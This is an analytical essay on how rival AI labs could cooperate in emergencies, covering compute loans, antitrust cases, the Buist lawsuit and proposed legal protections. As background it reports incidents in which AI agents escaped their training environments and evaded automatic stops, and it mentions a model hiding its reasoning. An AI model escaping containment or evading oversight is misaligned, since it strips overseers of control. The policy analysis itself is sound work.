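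A frontier lab was therefore lending something valuable to competitors, though it was helping them as owners of widely used software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own products without learning how Anthropic had built it. The partners shared access to the model to repair ordinary software, not other AI models.

OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to a small group first, at the US government's request. A limited release gives defenders a head start only while no other lab offers the public a comparable model.

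In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). It did not commit any lab to share fixes with another.

### The December statement on cryptography

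On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. In the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They do not mention showing each other their findings or say whether they found the same weaknesses.

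The two companies clearly shared an announcement and a timetable. Both will move their own systems to newer, "post-quantum" cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and will move critical systems sooner. Neither had to invent a fix or lend one, because the US standards agency NIST had already published standards for this cryptography, which is based on mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. The standards were ready before the emergency, as the Treasury's banknotes were in 1914, though organisations need months to install them.

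The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped it find, explaining in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that they did not currently affect any systems in use. The December secrecy does defenders little harm because, as with the 2008 patch, they can adopt the new standards without understanding what is wrong with the old cryptography.

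Both labs are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A shared filter would make sense, because if one lab's model refuses a user, that user can try the other's. The labs have not announced that they share one.

### Has OpenAI promised to help a rival?

OpenAI made a much broader promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

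The promise probably still stands. The charter was on OpenAI's website, with the clause intact, in late June 2026. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published that April, omits it. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The omission does not cancel the charter's promise, and Altman also promised to be open about any change in the company's principles. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

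OpenAI has also made commitments about the charter to two states. In October 2025, while restructuring its business, it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to publish the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) describes a similar condition in Delaware. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the clause does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. In September 2026 the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would keep it.

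The clause gives little guidance on responding to a dangerous model incident, even to a company determined to honour it. It applies when a rival is close to success rather than in trouble, and a lab whose model had just broken into someone's servers might not count as safety-conscious. OpenAI would have to judge that for itself and then negotiate the terms of its help, which the charter leaves to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI also does not seem to be preparing to stop competing. On November 30, it proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* while arguing that competition drives progress.

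### What would repay the lender?

A lab that helped a rival would have a much less certain claim to repayment than a bank that accepted a loan certificate. The bank knew what it would get back because a dollar was worth the same in every bank, and collateral and loss-sharing limited the bank's losses if the borrower failed.

Computing power is the closest thing labs have to cash. Suppose a lab decides to monitor all its suspect models, which run on 50,000 chips. At the one-fifth ratio that OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, the lab needs 10,000 more chips. A rival lends them for three days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, the loan is worth $2.16 million. Under the New York clearinghouse's 75% rule, the borrower would have to pledge $2.88 million of collateral, perhaps computing time it had reserved with a cloud company. It could later repay the loan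 in chip-hours, with a few extra as interest.

That price understates the cost to a lender that has to interrupt its own training. The borrower would be running secret models on a competitor's machines. Both problems look manageable, since some labs already rent computing from competitors. Anthropic, for instance, uses Google's chips. Labs could add emergency terms to such contracts now, while neither side is desperate.

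A filter or a set of training examples is less like cash because the lender still has it after lending it. But the lender gives up secrecy and perhaps some of its lead, and the borrower cannot give the knowledge back. Collateral would help only if someone could tell that the borrower had misused what it learned. The labs might do better to agree on a fee in advance, or to require the borrower to report every case where the fix failed. The lender could use those reports to improve its own version.

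Those who helped in 2008 and 2018 needed no such payment because they depended on the technology they were repairing. Google's own computers ran on the flawed processors, and a software maker gained little from a secure product if its customers could not trust the rest of the internet. Labs are in a similar position when an attacker refused by one lab can turn to another. They have less reason to help when a rival loses control of its model. An accident at one lab might lead to tighter rules for all of them, but unlike a bank failure, it might also send that lab's customers to its rivals.

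Cheap help would also reward carelessness. That complaint helped end cash pooling among New York's banks. If a lab had left its own safeguards switched off, as OpenAI had with its monitoring in July, a rival could reasonably charge it more or refuse to lend to it.

A fix can also do harm, as Intel's updates did. Even if a bill in Congress passed and gave such assistance antitrust protection, the lab sharing a fix would want the lab receiving it to test it and take responsibility for using it. The receiving lab would need to decide in advance who could accept those terms, since an alert could arrive on a weekend.

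## Does antitrust law forbid emergency cooperation between labs?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act probably allows rival labs to warn each other of a danger and share a fix, and it does not stop any lab from pausing alone. A binding joint pause is much riskier, because a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output and refuse to consider the labs' reasons for it. Courts have not ruled on emergency cooperation between AI developers, so these are predictions based on cases about other industries.

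### What counts as an agreement

A plaintiff first has to prove that the labs made an agreement, which need not be in writing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Justice Department guidance on criminal cases, which describes a "meeting of the minds" and treats the agreement itself as the offence. Labs that agreed to withhold a product could therefore have broken the law even if they soon changed their minds.

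Under antitrust law, similar behavior by competitors does not by itself amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. A lab that reads about a rival's accident and stops similar tests is in much the same position.

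But companies can reach an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew the others had received the same proposal. By that reasoning, if a lab messaged five rivals to propose a stop and they all stopped, a court might infer an agreement even if none of them had replied.

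| Response | What would count as an agreement | Likely test | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical warning | A standing arrangement to exchange warnings, but not one unprompted message | Rule of reason | Including prices, customers or launch dates |
| Shared fix | The terms on which one lab lends it to another | Rule of reason | A promise not to build a better fix, or a common charge to customers |
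| Pause that each lab chooses alone | Nothing, unless the labs gave each other assurances | None | Calls beforehand, or an offer to stop if others do |
| Pause triggered by a shared auditor | Matching contracts, if each lab signs because the others do | Uncertain | Whether one lab must stop over another's failure |
| Binding joint pause | The promise to stop | Per se rule, if the pause keeps products from customers | Covering only internal tests, or a government order to stop |

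### Warnings and fixes

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement is an agreement, but a plaintiff would have to show that it restrains trade unreasonably. Sharing a warning about a software flaw would be easy to defend.

A warning that carelessly revealed commercial plans would be harder to defend. Felstead points out that exchanging future prices, product plans or customer data can help competitors coordinate even if they never formally agree to. If OpenAI had told other labs in July which flaw its agents had used, they would have learned nothing about how it meant to compete. But if it had added that the incident would delay its next model until October, they would have known they could safely put off their own launches. Letting a rival examine an unreleased model carries a similar risk, because the rival may be able to guess what the lab is about to sell.

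Sharing a fix usually involves an agreement, since the labs have to settle who may use it and for what. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, wrote in a 1985 case that the rule of reason is the norm when firms become more productive by combining their efforts, and a joint repair fits that description. The danger is in any extra terms. If two labs agreed to add the same surcharge to pay for extra monitoring, they would be fixing a price. If the lab receiving the fix promised not to develop a better one, the labs would be giving up the competition that produces good fixes.

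In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement on pollution-control technology to avoid competing over the equipment and to delay installing it. Under the agreement, the companies shared the technology with each other free of charge. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

OpenAI's charter promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival close to building AGI could also raise antitrust problems. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help. Together, the withdrawal and the rival's consent might amount to an agreement that OpenAI leave the market. A lab that lends a fix in an emergency would face less legal risk if it kept competing.

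### Pauses that each lab chooses alone

Section 1 would not have applied even if five other labs had independently stopped work on the same day as OpenAI in July. Courts look for signs that such decisions were coordinated, such as earlier calls between the companies or behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A plaintiff could argue that a lab would never accept the cost of pausing without an assurance from its rivals. In an emergency the labs would have a fairly good answer, because any company has its own reasons to stop a test that might break into somebody's servers.

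A lab's offer to stop if its rivals do too is harder to defend. Under *Interstate Circuit*, rivals might accept the offer just by stopping. Anthropic's June statement about a verified pause came close to such an offer. An offer that everyone ignores is not an agreement, but it may still be legally risky. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a separate ban on unfair methods of competition, and has used it against companies whose invitations to collude nobody accepted.

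### Limits on output

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows why a joint pause is much riskier than a warning. Two universities' governing bodies sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs much of American college sport, over its limits on how many football games each college could televise. The Supreme Court said that competitors' agreements to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

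The Court, however, judged the NCAA under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because some restraints were essential for the product to exist. Colleges cannot play football against each other unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because its plan had raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and the Court did not accept its justifications.

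AI labs would struggle to use the same exception, since they already sell models without any agreement to pause. Felstead also cites the case for another exception, for arrangements that judges have little experience with, but the Court said that inexperience was not its reason. Inexperience has made the Court cautious in other cases, though, and an emergency pause between AI labs would certainly be new.

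### Safety as a defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason to a joint pause, the labs would want to argue that the pause protected the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried a similar argument in the 1970s. Its ethics code kept members from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society said that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger people.

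In 1978 the Supreme Court called the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competition endangered public safety "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful in its own industry. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the society was right about the danger. It also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services because it thought doing so would amount to repealing the Act.

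This is a problem for labs whose main reason for pausing is that racing makes AI dangerous. They might do better to argue that the pause would improve their products. After an incident like July's, customers may hesitate to let any lab's agents near their systems, and a short stop followed by a tested repair could restore their trust. The labs could argue that this helps competition, because customers would again be choosing between products they were willing to use. A judge might still ask why each lab could not repair its own models and advertise the result.

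The engineers' rule was also much broader than an emergency pause would be, because it was permanent and covered simple jobs as well as complicated ones. A court could follow the decision and still treat a three-day stop over one known flaw differently, but the labs could not count on that.

### Felstead's argument about effective pauses

Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in June 2026 that labs cannot easily design a pause that avoids the antitrust problem. An effective pause needs commitments, a duty to notify other labs, verification and consequences for defecting. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement and its terms.

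In most cartel cases, the plaintiff's lawyer has to piece together a secret deal from indirect evidence. If six labs had agreed to stop for 72 hours whenever one of them raised an alarm, the lawyer could show the court the contract, the message raising the alarm, the evaluator's report that every lab had complied, and the deposit that a lab would have lost by cheating. Without these, there would be less evidence of an agreement, but each lab would also have less reason to believe that the others had stopped.

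Felstead is right that a good pause would prove that the labs had an agreement, but that does not make the agreement unlawful. Under the rule of reason, the documents that prove it could also help the labs. A contract that names the trigger, the activity and the end date shows that they did not agree to anything wider, and an evaluator can confirm that they restarted on time. Labs that had relied on informal phone calls would have to persuade a jury that nobody mentioned launch dates. Under the per se rule, however, the court would not consider how careful the labs had been, and a clear contract would only make the plaintiff's case easier to prove.

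Felstead considers the shared-auditor version of the pausing scheme more defensible than a pact. An independent auditor who applied objective tests and had no discretion over the result would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason. He also suggests the auditor might count as a standard-setting body, since a federal statute applies the rule of reason to such bodies when they develop standards. But one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market, and if each lab signed because it knew the others were signing, the labs would look rather like the film distributors.

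Labs could reduce this risk if each promised the auditor to stop only when one of its own models failed. Or the auditor could warn every lab, let each decide what to do, and then publish which ones had stopped. That might be enough for a three-day emergency, in which a lab may be willing to pause once it knows that its rivals have. It would not be enough for a long pause, because each lab would have a growing incentive to restart. The labs would also have to avoid agreeing among themselves how to respond to the auditor's warnings.

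### Would a short, narrow pause get a fuller hearing?

The labs could reply that a brief stop for public safety is nothing like a cartel, and that a sensible judge would at least hear their reasons. Felstead partly supports this. In 2025 he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most safety cooperation under the rule of reason. But his examples were labs testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and developing models together. He saw a "considerable risk" in a formal agreement to pause. In June he allowed that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people other than the labs' customers.

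The labs' best argument is that the pause is narrow. If they had stopped only the riskiest hacking tests for three days in July, they would not have taken anything off the market, because no customer was buying those tests. A plaintiff could say that the stop delayed later products, but that is very different from limiting televised football games, as in *NCAA*. Agreeing to withhold a finished model from paying customers would be much closer to that conduct, even if the model were dangerous.

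A short pause does less harm than a long one, and a court would weigh that under the rule of reason. But a short duration would not protect the labs under the per se rule, which has no exception for brief agreements, such as an agreement to fix prices for a weekend.

Good motives would be the labs' weakest defense. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, whatever the merits of the cause. The lawyers stood to gain financially from the boycott, and a plaintiff would argue that labs likewise gain from any pause that spares them from competing.

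The labs therefore have a good case if they stop only internal tests, but a weak one if they jointly withhold products. A binding government order would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey it would not be conspiring. Informal encouragement from Washington would help much less because, as Felstead notes, a federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing.

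### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

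The suit rests on section 1 alone. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. They say Amodei proposed this, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis accepted the same day in public replies. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

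The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began before September. They say a group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and cite Chris Lehane's remark about OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also cite the July statement in which AI company employees acknowledged strong competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". That statement looks like weak evidence of a private deal, because the employees were asking the government to act. The plaintiffs themselves accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

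The plaintiffs also do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their objection to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's accountability with collective restraint. Stan adds that they do not allege the companies' safety concerns are fake. If *Professional Engineers* applies, they would not need to allege this, because even a sincere fear of competition is no defence.

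Amodei's essay had also asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Stan reports that the plaintiffs treat this request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. Both inferences are weak, because a company might ask for a waiver in order to obey the law, and Altman might have meant only work that OpenAI was free to do alone. But using such statements as evidence could discourage labs from raising legal questions in public, including questions about emergencies.

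The executives' statements were so vague that it is doubtful they agreed to anything definite. Altman's clearest commitment, to admit outside evaluators, does not limit output. The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI. Its alleged acceptance was a single short post by Musk, and Lehane did not name the company as part of the joint work. The alleged meetings since July could matter more if documents show that the companies discussed how fast to release models.

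The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, although their subscriptions cost the same as before. They say the agreement makes each subscription worth less than its price, because subscribers pay partly for ongoing improvements. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". According to Levine, they concede it has not yet shown up in any product.

To see what this theory would mean for an emergency pause, suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and the next model would be worth an extra $2 a month to each of them.

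| Delay caused by the agreement | Loss per subscriber | Total loss | After tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | $0.20 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Six months | $12 | $120 million | $360 million |

Courts can make any one member of a conspiracy pay all the damages. Even so, a large lab could easily afford the damages for a three-day pause, and its legal fees might well be higher. Damages for the slowdown that the plaintiffs allege would be far larger.

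The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, a court order against continuing the alleged agreement. The injunction could matter more to emergency planning because, if a judge worded it broadly, the labs' lawyers might hesitate over any joint stop, even one unrelated to pacing.

By October 3 all four companies had received the complaint but none had responded, according to Levine. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' a day later. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is scheduled for December 23, so on December 5 the case was at an early stage and the claims were still allegations. They concern pacing rather than an emergency pause, so the companies could lose without the court deciding whether rivals may pause together for three days after an accident.

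### Is the law the real obstacle?

Well before the lawsuit, Anthropic urged regulators to explain what safety coordination antitrust law allows. Felstead quotes the request from its 2024 submission to a US government agency. The same year, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left the labs with less official advice. The Frontier Model Forum's caution over distillation is still the best evidence that lawyers hold labs back.

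Rivalry, not antitrust law, discourages labs from slowing down alone. Nothing in section 1 would have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from taking up David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

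In 2023, before antitrust became part of the public argument, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead blames this on the labs' doubts that others would follow. He also thinks that fear of antitrust law discourages cooperation, and he wants the law to protect cooperation more clearly.

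Labs have also cooperated when it did not threaten their sales, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 tests and their joint statement on cryptography. Any worries their lawyers had evidently did not stop these projects. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a lab that fails to send a technical warning. The lab is more likely to be protecting its secrets or reputation, or to fear other lawsuits.

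Sacks's argument is weaker when the danger requires several labs to stop. A lab that pauses alone can make its own models safer, but it cannot stop a rival from running the same dangerous test. Rivalry would still be the bigger obstacle to a joint pause, because most labs would have to want one before the law could prevent it. But if they did want one, the legal risk could easily stop them. Felstead points out that a company's chief lawyer has to consider the risk of years in court even if the company would probably win. A lawyer on call at a weekend might need several days to be sure that a joint pause was legal, and by then the emergency could be over.

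## What legal protection could be in place before an emergency?

A federal statute would protect rival labs best, because it could cover a joint pause and would bind courts as well as prosecutors. Two senators introduced such a bill in July 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Until it does, the antitrust agencies could reassure labs about sharing warnings and fixes, and a state might be able to authorise a pause. All of these take preparation, so a lawyer who starts looking for protection after an alert will probably be too late.

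### The options compared

| Option | How soon labs could use it | What it could cover | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | At once, after months of drafting | Warnings, fixes, joint tests | Customers and states |
| Business review letter | Often months after the request | The plan in the request | Customers and states |
| Research joint-venture notice | Up to 90 days after signing a contract | Joint research and testing | Anyone, but not for triple damages |
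| Defense Production Act agreement | Months to set up, then at once | Action under an approved plan | Anyone, but following the plan is a defense |
| Schiff-Banks bill, if passed | At once, with notice before a joint delay | Six listed risks | Anyone, but labs win if they prove they qualify |
| State supervision | After the state passes a law and an official approves the plan | Whatever the state authorises and oversees | Other states, under their own laws |
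| Government order | As fast as officials act | Whatever the order requires | Few, if the order is lawful |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of warnings and joint tests, but the first three options offer little legal protection for a joint pause.

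### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can publish guidance on which agreements they would not challenge. They did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when companies were reluctant to tell competitors about attacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. But as Just Security explains, a statement about federal enforcement could not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law. Congress still passed a law 20 months later.

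The agencies could make that statement fairly easily, because technical details of an attack seldom reveal anything about prices or output. A joint pause is harder to protect, because a judge hearing a customer's suit would still have to follow *Professional Engineers*, whatever the agencies had promised.

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to ProMarket. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comment for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does most harm by leading companies to narrow, delay or never start projects. It cited an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage labs from testing each other's unreleased models. The Mercatus Center supported safe harbors,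 or a presumption of legality, for work that includes safety testing. By August the agencies had published no guidance on AI security.

A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department answers in a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Eleven days later the department cleared a plan by McKesson and four other medical distributors to help the government get protective equipment to hospitals. In July it allowed six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments.

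Even a seven-day review would have been slow for the incident of September 20, when an OpenAI model escaped from its training environment. If labs had asked that day to pause together, they could have expected an answer around September 27, shortly before OpenAI restarted training on October 1. But labs could ask before an emergency by submitting a standing plan for a 72-hour stop that lists the activities it covers. The department could then take months to review the plan without doing any harm. In an emergency, a lawyer on call would have the department's letter to consult, though it would describe only what the department intended when it wrote the letter, and customers could still sue.

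### Research joint ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

According to Just Security, this route is generally unavailable for AI security because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. That seems right for a researcher who wants to call a competitor about a flaw found that morning. But labs could sign a contract for a standing programme of joint tests well before it was needed, much as OpenAI and Anthropic planned their 2025 tests. They could not easily include a joint pause in that contract, because the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research or the sale of their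 products.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government invite competitors to make a "voluntary agreement" that serves national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that the parties could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less harm to competition. Officials run the meetings and keep records. A company that follows the resulting plan has a defense against suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

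The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in the pandemic to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The agreement took effect on August 17, 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The government has also kept a standing agreement with tanker owners so that the military can obtain ships quickly in a crisis. The tanker agreement is the better model for AI labs because the parties settle the terms before the crisis.

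Of the existing options, this one looks closest to what a joint pause would need. It can cover limits on output, and a public official is present while competitors discuss them. But the labs cannot start the process without the government, and the Trump administration has been hostile to an exemption.

### Government orders

Labs do not need an agreement with each other to obey a lawful order to stop, but the government needs a legal power suited to the danger. Export controls like those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which lasted 18 days according to Just Security, would be an awkward way to stop a test inside an American data centre.

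A government request gives labs much weaker legal protection than an order. Just Security describes an executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Suppose three labs agreed to give officials 90 days so that none of them lost ground by waiting longer than the others. The government might welcome this, but customers could still accuse the labs of agreeing to delay their products.

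### Could a state authorise a pause?

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has held since 1943 that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own decision to restrict competition. This exemption can also cover private companies if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what they do.

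Labs would find the second condition harder to meet. In 1992 the Court refused to protect title insurers whose joint rates took effect unless state officials objected, because the officials had barely checked them. In 2015 it added that a supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto it, and not be a competitor in the market. So a state could not protect the labs just by receiving and filing a notice from them.

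California, for example, could pass a law allowing a 72-hour joint pause once its Office of Emergency Services approved it in writing. The office already receives incident reports from AI developers. It would need someone on duty at weekends who understood the danger well enough to refuse a request, and who could end a pause early.

A state's protection would also have gaps. California could not waive Texas's antitrust law, and a court might doubt whether one state should decide when customers in the other 49 get a new model. Still, a state legislature may be willing to act when Congress is not.

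### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave the agencies' 2014 position the force of law. It lets competitors exchange technical signs of an attack, share defensive measures and help each other investigate without violating the antitrust laws. OpenAI could probably have relied on it in July to warn other labs about the flaw in JFrog's software. The act would be less useful for a warning that a model had learned to hide its reasoning, because that can happen without anyone attacking a computer system. Just Security concludes that the act does not cover the new AI risks.

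The protection is also temporary. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November. A later extension ran only to September 30, 2026, so a lab would have to confirm that Congress had renewed it again before relying on it.

### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, modeled on the 2015 act. Their bill has no expiry date. It uses the 2015 act's definition of the antitrust laws, which includes state laws consistent with the federal ones, so it would protect labs from more plaintiffs than agency guidance could.

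**Covered risks.** The bill applies to six kinds of risk. The examples here are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

| Covered risk | Possible example |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese lab copying an American model |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Astra's suspected hacking ability |
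| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or operators lose control of it | An agent that shuts down a power grid |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or stop it | The July and September escapes |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model that redesigns its successor without supervision |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | A flaw that would let thieves copy a model |

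The bill covers the "potential" for the harms it lists, so labs could act on a near miss. But the list leaves out some serious harms. If a model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, labs could not rely on the bill to discuss a joint response.

**Sharing and assistance.** Two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without telling the government. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it would cover most of the fixes one lab might lend another. The labs would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, though the bill allows an insubstantial part to serve other purposes. A lab that received help would need reasonable internal controls to limit its use for anything else. Labs would be wise to set up these controls early, because during an emergency they would have no time to decide who may read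 a rival's warning.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI if they first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply. Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes a duty to give notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

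The senators had proposed a weaker version ten days earlier as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 shows that the amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but did not expressly protect the agreement to delay. The July 23 bill does, which matters because the agreement is the offence under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

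A lab that was sued would bear the burden of showing that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The exemption would therefore not keep labs out of court, and a plaintiff could demand their messages to test their motives. It would still greatly improve the legal position of a joint pause, because safety would become a valid defense if the labs met that burden.

The protection for sharing and assistance does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information. The exclusion for price information might complicate a loan of computing power, since the labs would have to agree on a fee. They could mostly avoid this by setting terms in an ordinary contract beforehand.

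Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents these exclusions as limits on the whole bill, but in the bill's text they apply only to sharing and assistance. Labs that jointly refused to serve a company copying their models might therefore be excluded from the first protection, because they were boycotting a customer, but covered by the second, because they were limiting the use of AI and had given notice. Congress could easily clarify this.

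The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against the labs if they failed to prove their defense. The court could also stop them if their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if their motives were good. This second ground is a sensible check on, for example, a pause that took security tools away from hospitals under attack. But an unsympathetic administration could exploit it by arguing that any long delay helps China deploy dangerous AI first.

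The Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction. Under a strict reading, the department could not forward the notice to the government's own cybersecurity experts, so the labs would have to alert them separately. Customers might also never learn that competitors had agreed to keep a product from them. The clearinghouses kept similar secrets, but a lab has less excuse for secrecy once the danger is over.

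The bill deals only with antitrust. It would not stop the victim of an accident from using a lab's warning as evidence of what the lab knew, or stop a company from suing over a leaked trade secret.

### September 20 under the bill

The September escape shows how the bill might work on a weekend. The first two columns of the table follow OpenAI's timings. The last column shows what might have happened if the bill had been law and other labs had been willing to help.

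| Time since the agent got online | What happened at OpenAI | What labs could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | An alert fired | Nothing, until someone read it |
| 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledged the alert | OpenAI could warn its rivals |
| 42 minutes | The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm passed, if it applied | OpenAI could propose that others stop similar runs |
| 1 hour | The run continued | The labs could send their notice, then stop |
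| 2 hours | The run continued | Rivals could search their own records and lend staff |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff ended the run by hand | Rivals could keep their runs stopped until they had checked for the same gap |
| The following days | OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | The labs could send a wider notice and pause the same work |
| 11 days | OpenAI restarted training | Each lab could restart when it was ready |

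OpenAI could have stopped its own run at any point without the bill, but the labs would have needed the bill from about the first hour, when they agreed to stop together. A notice that covered only training runs with internet access would not protect the much wider pause that OpenAI adopted later. The labs would need a second notice, or a first one broad enough to allow for what they did not yet know. A broad notice would be harder to defend, because the bill requires the notice to identify a specific risk.

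A plaintiff might also argue that one escaped agent did not substantially reduce OpenAI's control, since staff eventually stopped it. The labs could answer that the automatic stop had failed and that the bill covers potential harm. I would be surprised if a court rejected a three-day pause for that reason, but the labs' lawyers would have to decide this within an hour.

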